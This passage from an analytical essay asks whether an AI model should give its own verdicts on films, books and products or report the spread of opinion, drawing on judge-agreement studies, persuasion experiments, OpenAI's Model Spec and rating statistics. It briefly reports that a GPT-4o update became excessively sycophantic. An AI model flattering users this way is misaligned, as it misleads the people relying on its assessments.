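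*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) gives an example of a model tracking a group. Sixteen practising managers read AI-written recommendations for ten business decisions and scored each one out of five on how well it respected the constraints, how far they agreed with it, how well it justified its advice and how easily a manager could act on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same recommendations. Its rank correlation with the managers' mean scores was 0.715, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation between two managers was only 0.158.

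The comparison flatters Claude. Much of what was peculiar to each manager had cancelled out of the mean, but the comparison between two managers included the peculiarities of both. It would be fairer to compare each manager with the mean of the others. The study doesn't give that figure, but a standard formula provides an estimate. If every pair of raters has correlation *r*, one rater's correlation with the mean of *n* others is

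*r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.158 and *n* = 15, this is about 0.34. Claude's 0.715 is still about twice as high, so Claude probably tracked the group better than a typical manager could. But the published figures make its advantage look more than fourfold. By the same reasoning, Claude's correlation with a single manager would average only about 0.33, so it would be a poor guide to what any one of them thought. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that all pairs agree equally and was designed for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

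Claude also matched the managers' ranking much better than their actual scores. Its average score was 3.53 and theirs was 4.58, and it came within one point of their mean in only 57.5 per cent of cases. As forecasts of the managers' scores, Claude's would have been about one point too low on average.

Claude matched the managers' mean most closely on particular qualities. The correlation was about 0.9 for respecting the constraints and for justification, but 0.70 for agreement with the recommendation, the criterion closest to an overall verdict. Each correlation is based on only ten recommendations, so the difference might be due to chance.

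### Firm about features, conditional about the verdict

A much larger study, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It gave 21 language models 50,013 pairs of answers to the same requests. Each model chose the better answer overall and also compared the two separately on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. The researchers excluded two models that strongly favoured answers because of their position. Any two of the remaining models agreed on 85.9 per cent of attribute comparisons when they chose different winners, compared with 91.9 per cent when they chose the same one.

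In one case, 19 models had to choose between two home-workout plans and split 11 to 8. All 19 judged one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer judged the other more insightful. They agreed on these differences but apparently weighted them differently.

To examine these priorities, Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

Pr(*A* wins) = σ(*b* + Σ *wₖdₖ*)

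Here *dₖ* indicates which answer has more of attribute *k*, *wₖ* is the weight of that attribute, and *b* allows for a general leaning towards one answer. The function σ (not the standard deviation above) turns the total into a probability. The estimated weights were stable for each model but differed between models. Even when two models agreed on every attribute on which they could be compared, with at least 20 such attributes, they chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time.

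New weights could also bring a model closer to a chosen standard. The researchers kept each model's attribute judgments fixed and learned new weights from labels recording human preferences, AI preferences or benchmark answers. Average agreement with labels not used to learn the weights rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent.

These results suggest a middle position between giving a single verdict and only reporting critics' opinions. An assistant can describe a work's features with confidence and make its verdict depend on what the user values. For the invented film, it might say, "It's long, beautifully shot and has almost no dialogue. You'll probably love it if you watch films for atmosphere, but I wouldn't recommend it if you want a plot."

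Such an answer can be more informative without being less calibrated. Half of the film's viewers liked it, so giving everyone a 50 per cent chance of liking it would be calibrated but uninformative. Suppose half of viewers care most about atmosphere, and 85 per cent of them like the film, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The overall share is still 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 50 per cent. But an assistant that asked users what they cared about, then predicted "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second, would be right for 85 per cent of users.

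Sometimes no condition is necessary. If one vacuum cleaner is cheaper, quieter and more powerful than another, and no worse in any other way, no reasonable set of priorities favours the other one. Hume's comparison of Milton and Ogilby seems easy for much the same reason. Beethoven's Fifth and "Three Blind Mice" are less clear-cut, since a parent who wants a song to teach a toddler should choose the nursery rhyme. Hume allowed for this by saying that people should judge a work by how well it serves its purpose.

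The evidence for being firm about features has limits. Cao and colleagues studied answers written for chatbots, not novels or films. They counted an attribute comparison only when both models gave the same answer after the order of the pair was reversed, which leaves out many of the hardest comparisons. Language models may also agree because they learned from similar text. Seven human raters showed the same pattern, agreeing on 92.8 per cent of attribute comparisons and 57.6 per cent of overall choices, but they rated only 21 selected cases.

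Some descriptions of a work's features are also verdicts. Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but that critics who seem to agree often mean quite different things by the words. An assistant that calls prose elegant therefore commits itself to less than it appears to, whereas any viewer can check its claim that a film has no dialogue for the first forty minutes.

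For papers and products, the most important features are often matters of fact, and the models agreed less about those. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2 per cent of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0 per cent of the time. An assistant should therefore check a proof before saying firmly whether it holds. If the proof fails, the verdict shouldn't depend on what the user values.

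## The case for withholding a verdict

One argument for withholding a verdict is that nobody can properly judge a work they haven't experienced, and an assistant has never watched a film. Another is that a system that answers millions of people has too much influence over taste to take sides.

### Judging a work one has not experienced

The philosopher Richard Wollheim named the acquaintance principle in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980). It holds that judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, and that people can pass them on to one another only within very narrow limits. Ordinary speech gives the principle some support. Someone who hasn't seen a film can state its length as a fact after hearing it from a friend. If the friend says the film is beautiful, though, they would normally repeat this as "Apparently it's beautiful", because "It's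 beautiful" suggests that they have watched it. An assistant that calls a film beautiful based on its reviews therefore falsely suggests that it has watched the film, even if every reviewer agrees.

Kant gave an early version of the argument. He wrote that if someone doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred people praising it can't force him to agree, although their praise may make him doubt whether he has trained his taste well enough.

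Philosophers now discuss the principle mainly by asking whether testimony can teach a person that a film is excellent. Optimists think it can. Robert Hopkins's 2011 article *How to Be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* separated two possible reasons for pessimism. Either testimony can't supply aesthetic knowledge at all, or it can, but some further norm forbids people to rely on it, such as a requirement to grasp for oneself what makes the work good. Hopkins found the appeal to a norm more promising. C. Thi Nguyen has offered a related explanation, that people value working out a judgment for themselves as well as getting it right. On that account, a person who takes a verdict from an assistant misses part of what they value, much like someone who copies the answers to a crossword.

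Aaron Meskin gives a more practical explanation, that people are right to be wary of aesthetic testimony because much of it is unreliable. If he is right, a long record of accurate verdicts would make an AI assistant worth believing, though no record could satisfy a norm like the one Hopkins describes.

Even a pessimist about aesthetic testimony can accept that people may reasonably act on what others say. Someone who chooses a film because a trusted friend loved it can form their own judgment after seeing it. The acquaintance principle therefore gives an assistant a reason not to assert that a film is beautiful, but no reason to withhold a recommendation or a report of what critics thought. The principle hardly applies to the suction of a vacuum cleaner or the soundness of a proof, which people properly accept on authority.

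### Whether a model can be acquainted with a work

Whether a model has experienced a work depends on what counts as experience. If experience means access to the features that make the work good or bad, a model given the full text of a novel has it. A model given a film's screenplay has the plot and dialogue, but not the acting, photography, music or pace of the cutting, so it could judge the screenplay as writing but not the film. A model given only reviews has only other people's judgments, which the acquaintance principle excludes as a basis for its own. The case is less clear when a model has processed every word of a novel in training but can recall only fragments.

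Defenders of the principle usually allow some substitutes for the original, since people judge paintings from good photographs and symphonies from recordings. A model that can process images and sound might take in a film in a similar way. For some works, even a description may be enough. Many people feel able to judge Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he submitted to an exhibition as art, without seeing it.

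If a judgment of taste rests on pleasure, as Kant thought, a model could make one only if it could feel pleasure, and nobody knows whether it can. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to treat its own consciousness as a matter of debate, and describes the assistant as having vast knowledge "without first-hand human experience". An assistant that follows this guidance can't claim to have enjoyed a film. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". An assistant could follow it by saying, "I've read the screenplay and about forty reviews, but I haven't seen the film." That would remove the false impression that it had watched the film, and it wouldn't withhold anything useful.

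### How far AI summaries move people

The argument from influence needs evidence that people change their opinions of works because of what an AI system tells them. The nearest experiment concerns shopping. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 American adults a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags from Amazon, and asked them to imagine buying each one for a friend. Participants read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. After each step, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

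The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to make a wholly positive and a wholly negative version of each, describing the camera's autofocus as "fast" in one and "slow" in the other. They also selected reviews that were either all favourable or all unfavourable, so that they could pair a summary with reviews that contradicted it.

On average, attitudes moved 0.64 points towards the summary, and intentions to buy moved 0.61 points. The effect depended heavily on the order and on whether the summary was negative. For a participant with an average prior rating, the fitted model implies these changes in attitude:

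| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary shown before the reviews | 0.30 points up | 1.48 points down |
| Summary shown after the reviews | 0.16 points up | 0.62 points down |

Part of the difference between the effects of positive and negative summaries may come from the rating scale. If the product description had already given people a fairly favourable view of the product, a positive summary had little room to raise their ratings.

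Wang and colleagues found that people sided with the reviews when these conflicted with the AI summary, though they had expected the reverse. The two sources had similar effects on attitudes when they agreed, but when they conflicted, the reviews moved attitudes about 0.69 points further than the summary did, and 46 per cent of attitude ratings didn't change after the summary, compared with 23 per cent after the reviews. The result doesn't prove that people trust any human over any AI, because four vivid accounts from customers may outweigh one paragraph.

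Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but it had the larger effect in about 27 or 28 per cent. A user who says they ignore an assistant's opinions may therefore be wrong.

This experiment offers only limited reassurance about assistants. The reviews could correct a misleading summary because every participant had to read them. Someone who asks an assistant about a film often sees only its answer, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links below it. The researchers also chose products whose quality buyers can assess in advance, and excluded products like books, which people have to experience to judge. They suggest that recommendations from friends with similar tastes may matter more for films.

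A larger study tested a weaker kind of exposure. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 participants mock pages of search results about four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one, at the top or in the middle, that stressed either benefits or harms. Summaries stressing benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and those stressing harms made them less favourable by 0.27. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would put about 60 per cent of the people who saw a summary beyond the average of those who didn't, compared with 50 per cent if the summary had no effect.

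Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing a summary at the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

The study was about public issues, not works, and it isn't obvious whether influence is a bigger or smaller concern with works. People probably have weaker opinions of a film they haven't seen than of a public controversy, which would make them easier to influence. But they can correct a mistaken impression of a film by watching it, unless the impression keeps them from watching.

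### One system and many listeners

An assistant can have a larger effect on overall opinion than a critic without being more persuasive. Suppose a verdict moves each listener by 0.64 points, the average effect of the shopping summaries. If 1,000 people each consulted a different critic, and each critic was independently as likely to praise a film as to pan it, most of the effects would cancel out. Average opinion would typically shift by only 0.64/√1,000, or about 0.02 points. If all 1,000 got the same verdict from the same assistant, average opinion would shift by the full 0.64 points. Real critics influence one another and often agree, so the real difference is smaller, but it grows with the number of people who use one system.

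An assistant's influence can be good: one that warned every parent about a dangerous changing table would do a lot of good. Influence is most worrying when the verdict is wrong or when people's tastes legitimately differ, as they do with many films.

Influence is also a poor reason to prefer silence to a report of the spread. Amazon's AI summaries begin "Customers say" and attribute every judgment to buyers, yet the edited versions still changed people's minds. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Govers and colleagues of social media discussions. In that study, AI summaries made polarised discussions look balanced, and people conformed more to the majority when they saw the percentage of commenters who agreed. An assistant that only reported the spread would influence people too, as would one that only described the work. Still, some participants in the shopping experiment asked to see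 the distribution of ratings, so people may want this kind of influence when it helps them weigh an individual opinion.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, is reorganised around five values, as the company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That could favour withholding a verdict so that users reach their own, or giving one so that they have more information.

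The revision also explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand a person's preferences. This weakens the case for withholding a verdict, since the assistant may already know the user's taste. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows the model to raise points a user would care about on reflection, but forbids it from treating its prediction of what they would decide as their decision. For example, it could warn someone that they will probably find a film slow, but it shouldn't quietly drop the film from a list they asked for.

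Mowshowitz compared the new text with its predecessor and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. However, OpenAI changed some defaults, and Constantin noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that it dropped most of its rules on style. The detailed rules of October 2025 are therefore better evidence of OpenAI's general approach than of its current instructions.

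Those rules draw on all three policies. The rule about giving views attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence favours reporting the spread, while other rules favour a verdict. OpenAI wants the assistant to answer questions directly instead of listing facts, and to treat users' own work as a "firm sounding board" would instead of handing out praise. On moral questions, however, the assistant should generally set out the considerations without taking a stance. When a user asks whether it prefers the current or the former president, the approved answer is to decline to choose.

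OpenAI also warns against declining too readily. It calls refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because silence tacitly endorses the prevailing account. OpenAI wrote this about events such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and few films are controversial in the same way, but a similar point applies to criticism. If an assistant won't discuss whether a celebrated novel deserves its fame, it leaves the novel's reputation unchallenged.

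Another default makes calibrated verdicts harder to give. Unless someone asks for figures, the October 2025 assistant should express uncertainty in ordinary words such as "I think" and avoid percentages. That is pleasant to read, but "I think you'll like it" could mean a 55 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance, so it is hard to check against results. The rule covers only the assistant's own uncertainty, so the assistant can still report that 70 per cent of critics liked a film.

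### The haiku example

OpenAI's rules on flattery include a critique of a haiku. A user asks what the assistant thinks of "10:30 pm, hotel room, mcrib fries & mcflurry". Traditional haiku in English have 17 syllables, in lines of five, seven and five. This one has 15 when read aloud.

In the approved reply, the assistant praises the poem's unexpected detail and its contrast between a quiet room and an indulgent meal. It suggests adding a sensory detail, such as the warmth of the fries. It points out that the poem departs from the traditional syllable pattern, but says this is fine in a modern haiku. It calls the whole "unique and evocative" and asks whether that was what the user was going for. In the rejected reply, the assistant also praises the poem and its imagery, but never mentions the syllables.

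Both replies contain a favourable verdict, so OpenAI's objection to the rejected one concerns what it leaves out. The approved reply is firm about a feature anyone can check and less firm about its importance, much like the conditional verdicts in the previous section. The remark about modern haiku comes closest to reporting the spread because it acknowledges more than one standard, but it doesn't show how many readers hold each. The closing question defers to the user's intentions, as an assistant that withheld a verdict might. The user still doesn't learn whether an editor would probably publish the poem, which may be the most important thing to know for someone thinking of submitting it to a magazine.

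### Whether the models follow the rules

Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules discouraged this. The section "Praise for the user's own work" covers how common such flattery is.

OpenAI has since published its own test of compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 specific rules. GPT-5 Thinking scored each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. The compliance rate was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

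The highest-scoring model also did the grading, which may have raised its score. The researchers checked the scoring guides against responses labelled by people, which reduces the risk of error but doesn't rule out a bias toward responses like the grader's own. The test also averaged fewer than three conversations per rule, too few to show how reliably a model follows any one rule, such as the one about firm feedback. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the overall percentages too seriously, because the percentages don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since they published these results.

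### What silence costs and what it reveals

The most familiar complaint about withholding a verdict is that it is unhelpful. Someone in a shop choosing between two vacuum cleaners doesn't want to hear that tastes vary. Asking about the user's preferences first is better than refusing, but it still delays the answer. An assistant could avoid this delay by following OpenAI's October 2025 rules, under which it should usually attempt an answer and mention what further information would improve it, unless a wrong guess would have serious consequences or the request is too unclear. For a film, it might say, "Most people who like slow dramas enjoyed this one. If you tell me a few films you love, I can be more specific."

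An assistant can also reveal a judgment without stating one. It could say that the invented film from the earlier sections has "long, quiet scenes that give you time to look around" or that it "goes on for ages and hardly anyone speaks". Both are accurate, but only the first sounds like a recommendation. Choosing which facts to mention has a similar effect, as does comparing the film with a masterpiece.

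An assistant that withholds its verdict selectively still reveals something about its opinion. Suppose it considers 400 of 1,000 films good and the other 600 poor. It praises 350 of the good films and declines to judge the remaining 650. When it declines to judge a film, there is a 92 per cent chance that it thinks the film is poor, and regular users will work this out. To prevent this, it would have to decline just as often for films it admires, which means withholding praise that users would have found helpful.

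Users can also insist on an answer. Jee and Shaw's film rankings came from forced choices, so withholding a verdict may only hide preferences that a slightly different question would reveal. In one of OpenAI's October 2025 examples, a user claims they will be punished unless the assistant picks a side in a debate. The approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce "YES". This is harmless as a joke, but the model isn't flipping a real coin, so the result may depend on leanings it acquired in training. If a user insists that the assistant choose between two films, it would do better to name one, give its reason and say if the choice was close.

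Withholding makes most sense for people who want to reach their own judgment, such as a student writing about a poem or a member of a prize jury. The assistant can answer their questions about metre or sources and save its opinion until they have given theirs. In the shopping experiment, AI summaries had less than half as much effect on attitudes when people had already read the reviews, so an opinion given later may be less likely to displace the user's own. But once the assistant knows what the user thinks, it may simply agree.

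## How far people agree about a work, and which record to trust

If people mostly agreed about works, it would matter much less whether an assistant reported opinion or gave a verdict. Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, measured agreement using 566,121 ratings that 67,012 readers gave to 49,674 books on Goodreads, a website where readers give books one to five stars. They found users by inserting random numbers into the site's web address, and collected up to twenty reviews from each.

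### How much of a rating comes from the book

A rating can be high because the book is good or because the reader is generous. Rosenbusch and Korthals separated the two with a statistical model:

rating = overall average + book effect + reader effect + remainder

The book effect is how far a book's ratings tend to lie above or below the overall average. The reader effect is the same measure for a reader, so someone who gives nearly everything five stars has a positive reader effect. The remainder is whatever these two effects don't account for, including a reader's particular liking for a particular book. Each part has a variance, the average squared distance from its mean, and the three variances add up to the variance of the ratings. A part's variance share is its fraction of that total.

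Differences between books accounted for 3.53 per cent of the variance and differences between readers for 30.28 per cent, leaving 66.19 per cent. Rosenbusch and Korthals had predicted, from earlier work on jokes, that books would account for between five and nine per cent.

The reader share measures how generously people rate, not how much they disagree about books. Two readers can rank the same books in the same order while one gives mostly fives and the other mostly threes. Disagreement about which books are better is part of the remainder, along with passing moods and careless clicks. Even with generosity taken out, books account for only 3.53/(100 − 30.28), or about 5 per cent, of the variation that is left, so readers agree very little.

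The researchers repeated the analysis on several parts of the data:

| Ratings analysed | Share due to the book | Share due to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.53% | 30.28% |
| Written fiction only | 3.23% | 29.61% |
| The half of books with the fewest ratings | 3.23% | 40.76% |
| Without readers who gave every book the same rating | 4.30% | 23.14% |
| Readers who had liked at least two books of the same genre | 3.86% | 22.63% |
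| Practised reviewers | 7.67% | 18.19% |

Hume expected practice to bring good judges closer together. The book's share of the variance was about twice as high among practised reviewers, defined as those who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, but it was still less than 10 per cent. Liking the genre made almost no difference.

Rosenbusch and Korthals also looked at 58,199 written reviews, reasoning that people who write a review are more likely to have read the book. A small language model classified each review as positive or negative. Books accounted for 4.14 per cent of the variance and reviewers for 13.85 per cent, so careless star ratings can't explain most of the disagreement.

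### What reviewers choose to mention

Readers who disagree about a book's merit might still notice the same things in it. To check, Rosenbusch and Korthals had GPT-4o label 26,699 reviews of fiction by whether the reviewer mentioned being bored, addicted or confused, and whether they discussed the characters or the author's style. Its labels matched human ones 98.6 per cent of the time on a test set of 200 reviews.

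A reviewer's comments on another book predicted whether they would raise these topics better than someone else's comments on the same book did. For example, a review was about twice as likely to call a book addictive if the same person had said this about a different book, but only about 1.5 times as likely if a different person had said it about the same book. Unusual books can be exceptions. When the researchers looked up Italo Calvino's *If on a Winter's Night a Traveler*, almost all the latest reviews called it confusing or challenging.

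This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that evaluators agree more about features than about overall merit. However, that study asked about every feature, while Goodreads reviewers wrote about whatever they chose. An assistant that reports the reasons in reviews should therefore be wary of claiming that "only one reader in ten found it slow", because the other nine may have found it slow without mentioning it.

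### Limits of the Goodreads figures

A variance share depends on which works are in the sample. Goodreads mostly lists published books, and editors have already rejected the worst manuscripts. If adding those manuscripts made the variance between books ten times as large and changed nothing else, the books' share of the variance would rise from 3.5 to about 27 per cent, although readers would disagree about each book as much as before.

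Readers also choose their own books. Few people who hate horror will rate a horror novel, so its ratings come mainly from people who expected to enjoy it. This makes books' ratings look more alike than they would if everyone read everything. Goodreads doesn't ask most raters to prove they have read the book, and ratings from people who haven't read it add noise. Both problems probably make agreement look lower than it is. But readers can see a book's average before they rate it, which may draw their ratings together.

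Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that someone looking for an enjoyable book should place no value on a stranger's opinion. That is fair for one stranger's star rating of a published book, but it doesn't mean that all books are equally good, and it has little bearing on the average of many ratings.

### A stable average of people who disagree

The book share is also the correlation to expect between two randomly chosen readers' ratings of the same books, so *r* = 0.0353. The Spearman-Brown formula uses this to estimate the reliability of an average, meaning how closely the average of *k* readers' ratings would correlate with the average of another *k* readers' ratings:

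reliability = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

For ten readers, this is 0.353/1.318, or about 0.27. For a hundred readers, it is 3.53/4.495, or about 0.79. The formula given earlier for one rater and the mean of others shows how well the same averages predict a single new reader:

| Ratings averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one new reader's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
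| 10 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.19 |

The average of a thousand ratings hardly changes when a different thousand readers supply them. But its correlation with a new reader's ratings can't exceed the square root of 0.0353, or about 0.19, however many ratings are averaged.

Suppose, for example, that star ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one star. A book's true average would then typically differ from the overall average by about 0.19 stars, while ratings of the same book would have a standard deviation of about 0.98 stars. If one random reader rates an average book and another rates a book that is 0.19 stars better, the better book scores higher only about 55 per cent of the time. With 100 readers for each book, it scores higher about 91 per cent of the time.

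The average opinion of a work can therefore be stable even when readers disagree widely about it. An assistant can be confident that readers as a group prefer one novel to another and still have almost no idea which one a particular stranger would prefer.

### How far expert reviewers agree

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how far experts agree by having two separate committees judge the same papers. In 2014, the conference's chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers randomly into two groups (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, the chairs made a new random division of reviewers for each paper and didn't tell the committees that a second copy existed (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

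| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share of split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In both years, the committees made the same decision on roughly three papers in four, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Overall agreement was higher because most submissions are papers that both committees easily agree to reject. The 2021 total for papers accepted by neither committee includes 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent of papers.

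Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance in the 2014 scores into the same three parts as for the Goodreads ratings. The paper accounted for 1.28, the reviewer's generosity for 0.24 and the remainder for 1.27. The paper's share of the variance was therefore 46 per cent, thirteen times the share for books on Goodreads.

This probably overstates how far the reviewers agreed. With generosity removed, it implies a correlation of about 0.50 between two reviewers. From that, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between the averages of two groups of three, but the actual figure was 0.55. Working backwards from 0.55 gives a correlation of only about 0.29 between two reviewers on different committees. Reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, which may have brought their scores closer to each other's but not to the other committee's.

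Even 0.29 is far above the 0.05 for Goodreads readers after the same correction. Expertise may be one reason. Others may be that conference submissions range from excellent to very poor, and that reviewers follow written criteria such as originality and technical soundness, while Goodreads users can rate books on anything they like.

The reviewers agreed least about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The 2014 scores also did little to identify influential papers. Among accepted papers, the correlation between scores and later citations was 0.05, compared with 0.22 among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace. Accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation, and citations are only a rough measure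 of merit. Still, the results suggest reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than great ones.

Disagreement between committees also has several causes. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the people who had overseen split decisions, and 48 per cent of responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a serious flaw in the method that the other had missed. An assistant that reported such a case as "experts are divided" would present an oversight as a difference of opinion.

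Agreement also doesn't prove that reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers according to their number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

### Who leaves a rating

Conference reviewers must score the papers that chairs assign them, but website ratings come only from people who chose the work and then chose to rate it. Product ratings often form a J shape, with many five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between. In Amazon data from 2005, between 72 and 78 per cent of ratings for books, DVDs and videos had four or five stars.

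Hu, Pavlou and Zhang explained the J shape in 2009 by two kinds of self-selection. People who expect to dislike a product rarely buy it, which removes many low ratings. Among buyers, those with strong feelings are more likely to post, which removes many middling ones. An invented product with 1,000 buyers shows how strong the second effect can be:

| Stars | Buyers with this opinion | Share of them who post | Ratings posted | Share of posted ratings |
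|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 25% | 15 | 16% |
| 2 | 140 | 5% | 7 | 8% |
| 3 | 300 | 2% | 6 | 6% |
| 4 | 300 | 5% | 15 | 16% |
| 5 | 200 | 25% | 50 | 54% |

The buyers' true average is 3.44 stars, and the posted average is 3.84. The distribution changes more than the average. Only 6 per cent of buyers would give one star, but 16 per cent of posted ratings are one star, and the share of five-star ratings rises from 20 to 54 per cent. A shopper would think the product divided people sharply, even though the most common opinions among all buyers were three and four stars.

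Hu, Pavlou and Zhang tested their explanation by having everyone in an experiment rate the same music CD, *Mr. A-Z*. The ratings had a single peak, with only 3 per cent at five stars and 7 per cent at one star, while Amazon's ratings of the same CD were J-shaped and had a higher average. Since the participants hadn't chosen the CD, the experiment removed both kinds of self-selection at once and can't show which mattered more. The participants were also a different population from Amazon's raters, because people who buy a CD may in fact like it more than people who hear it for an experiment.

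The distortion depends on the website. Schoenmueller (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, studied more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most reviews on most platforms were at the extremes, and this tendency was stronger where customers were more selective about what they reviewed. Two websites could therefore show different spreads for the same film even if their users had identical opinions.

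### Critics and audiences

Critics review films as a job, so they have less reason than users to write only about the ones that thrilled or appalled them. *A Statistical Measure of a Population's Propensity* compared 1,392 ratings by critics with 63,889 by users, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The two groups had very similar means and standard deviations, but critics' ratings mostly formed a curve around the middle, while almost half of users' ratings were 5 and 18 per cent were 1. An assistant that checked only the mean and standard deviation would have missed this difference.

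The users who posted ratings weren't typical of audiences either. An estimated 74 per cent were male, compared with 49 per cent of American moviegoers, and 58 per cent were between 18 and 29, compared with 35 per cent of moviegoers.

Critics also tend to agree with one another. In *A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024), the ratings of 14 professional critics correlated more closely with each other than with those of 120 amateurs. Some amateurs, though, had tastes so close to the critics' that you couldn't have identified them as amateurs from their ratings alone.

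Film critics' and audiences' average scores are fairly close. Follows's *Are film critics losing sync with audiences?* found a strong but incomplete correlation between them. Follows's *Do film critics and film audiences agree?*, which covered 2,000 high-grossing films, found the widest gaps in horror, romantic comedies and thrillers, and concluded that critics are tougher and use a broader range of scores. Part of the difference in range may come from how review websites calculate critics' scores.

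### How review websites calculate a score

The Tomatometer on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects film and television reviews, is the percentage of critics' reviews that are positive. A film with at least 60 per cent is "Fresh". Stat Significant's *Is Rotten Tomatoes Still Reliable?* points out that three stars out of five and a rave both count as positive.

Metacritic instead converts each review to a score out of 100, estimating one if the critic gave none, and takes a weighted average in which some critics and publications count for more. It refuses to disclose the weights (*Can you tell me how each of the different critics are weighted*, 2023). For films and albums, it then grades the averages on a curve, which generally pushes high scores up and low scores down. The curve is one reason for caution about the broad range that Follows found among critics, since the comparison used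 these published scores.

Two invented films, each with ten reviews, show how much the method matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out the curve.

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' scores | Ten of 60 | Seven of 100, three of 10 |
| Positive reviews | 100% | 70% |
| Plain average | 60 | 73 |
| Average if B's three hostile critics count double | 60 | 58 |

Film A has a much higher percentage of positive reviews than film B, although nobody loved it. Film B has the higher plain average, but falls slightly behind when hostile critics count for more. As with the earlier film whose ratings had two peaks, none of these figures shows how sharply critics disagree about film B. According to Metacritic, a film whose reviews are completely divided should score close to 50.

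A Tomatometer of 70 per cent means that 70 per cent of critics' reviews were positive, though people often read it as seven out of ten. Rotten Tomatoes' audience score, the Popcornmeter, is also a percentage, and counts ratings of 3.5 stars or more as positive. Metacritic's critic score is a weighted average, so a gap between it and the Popcornmeter may reflect the different formulas as well as any disagreement between critics and audiences. An assistant that quotes any of these scores should say what the score measures.

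### Coordinated ratings

Some people rate a work to change its score, and may never have seen it. Follows, in *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score*, examined more than 85 million votes on the film database IMDb. He compared each film's shares of one-star and ten-star votes with the usual shares for films from the same country with similar scores, and found that over 10 per cent of films had an abnormal number of one-star votes, ten-star votes or both. These films may not all have been targets of a campaign, since some films inspire unusual devotion or anger.

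IMDb responds by giving votes different weights. According to TheWrap's *‘The Little Mermaid’ Review-Bombing Prompts IMDb to Tweak Rating System*, more than 17,000 of about 43,000 early votes on Disney's 2023 remake gave it one star. In the *Daily Dot*, Baker-Whitelaw linked the votes to a racist backlash against the film's lead actress and reported an unweighted average of 4.7, compared with the 7.0 that IMDb displayed.

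Removing every one-star vote would raise an average of 4.7 to about 7.1, so IMDb's correction had nearly the same effect as ignoring all of them. Some of those votes must have come from people who saw the film and hated it. IMDb's formula is secret, so outsiders can't tell how it treated those votes.

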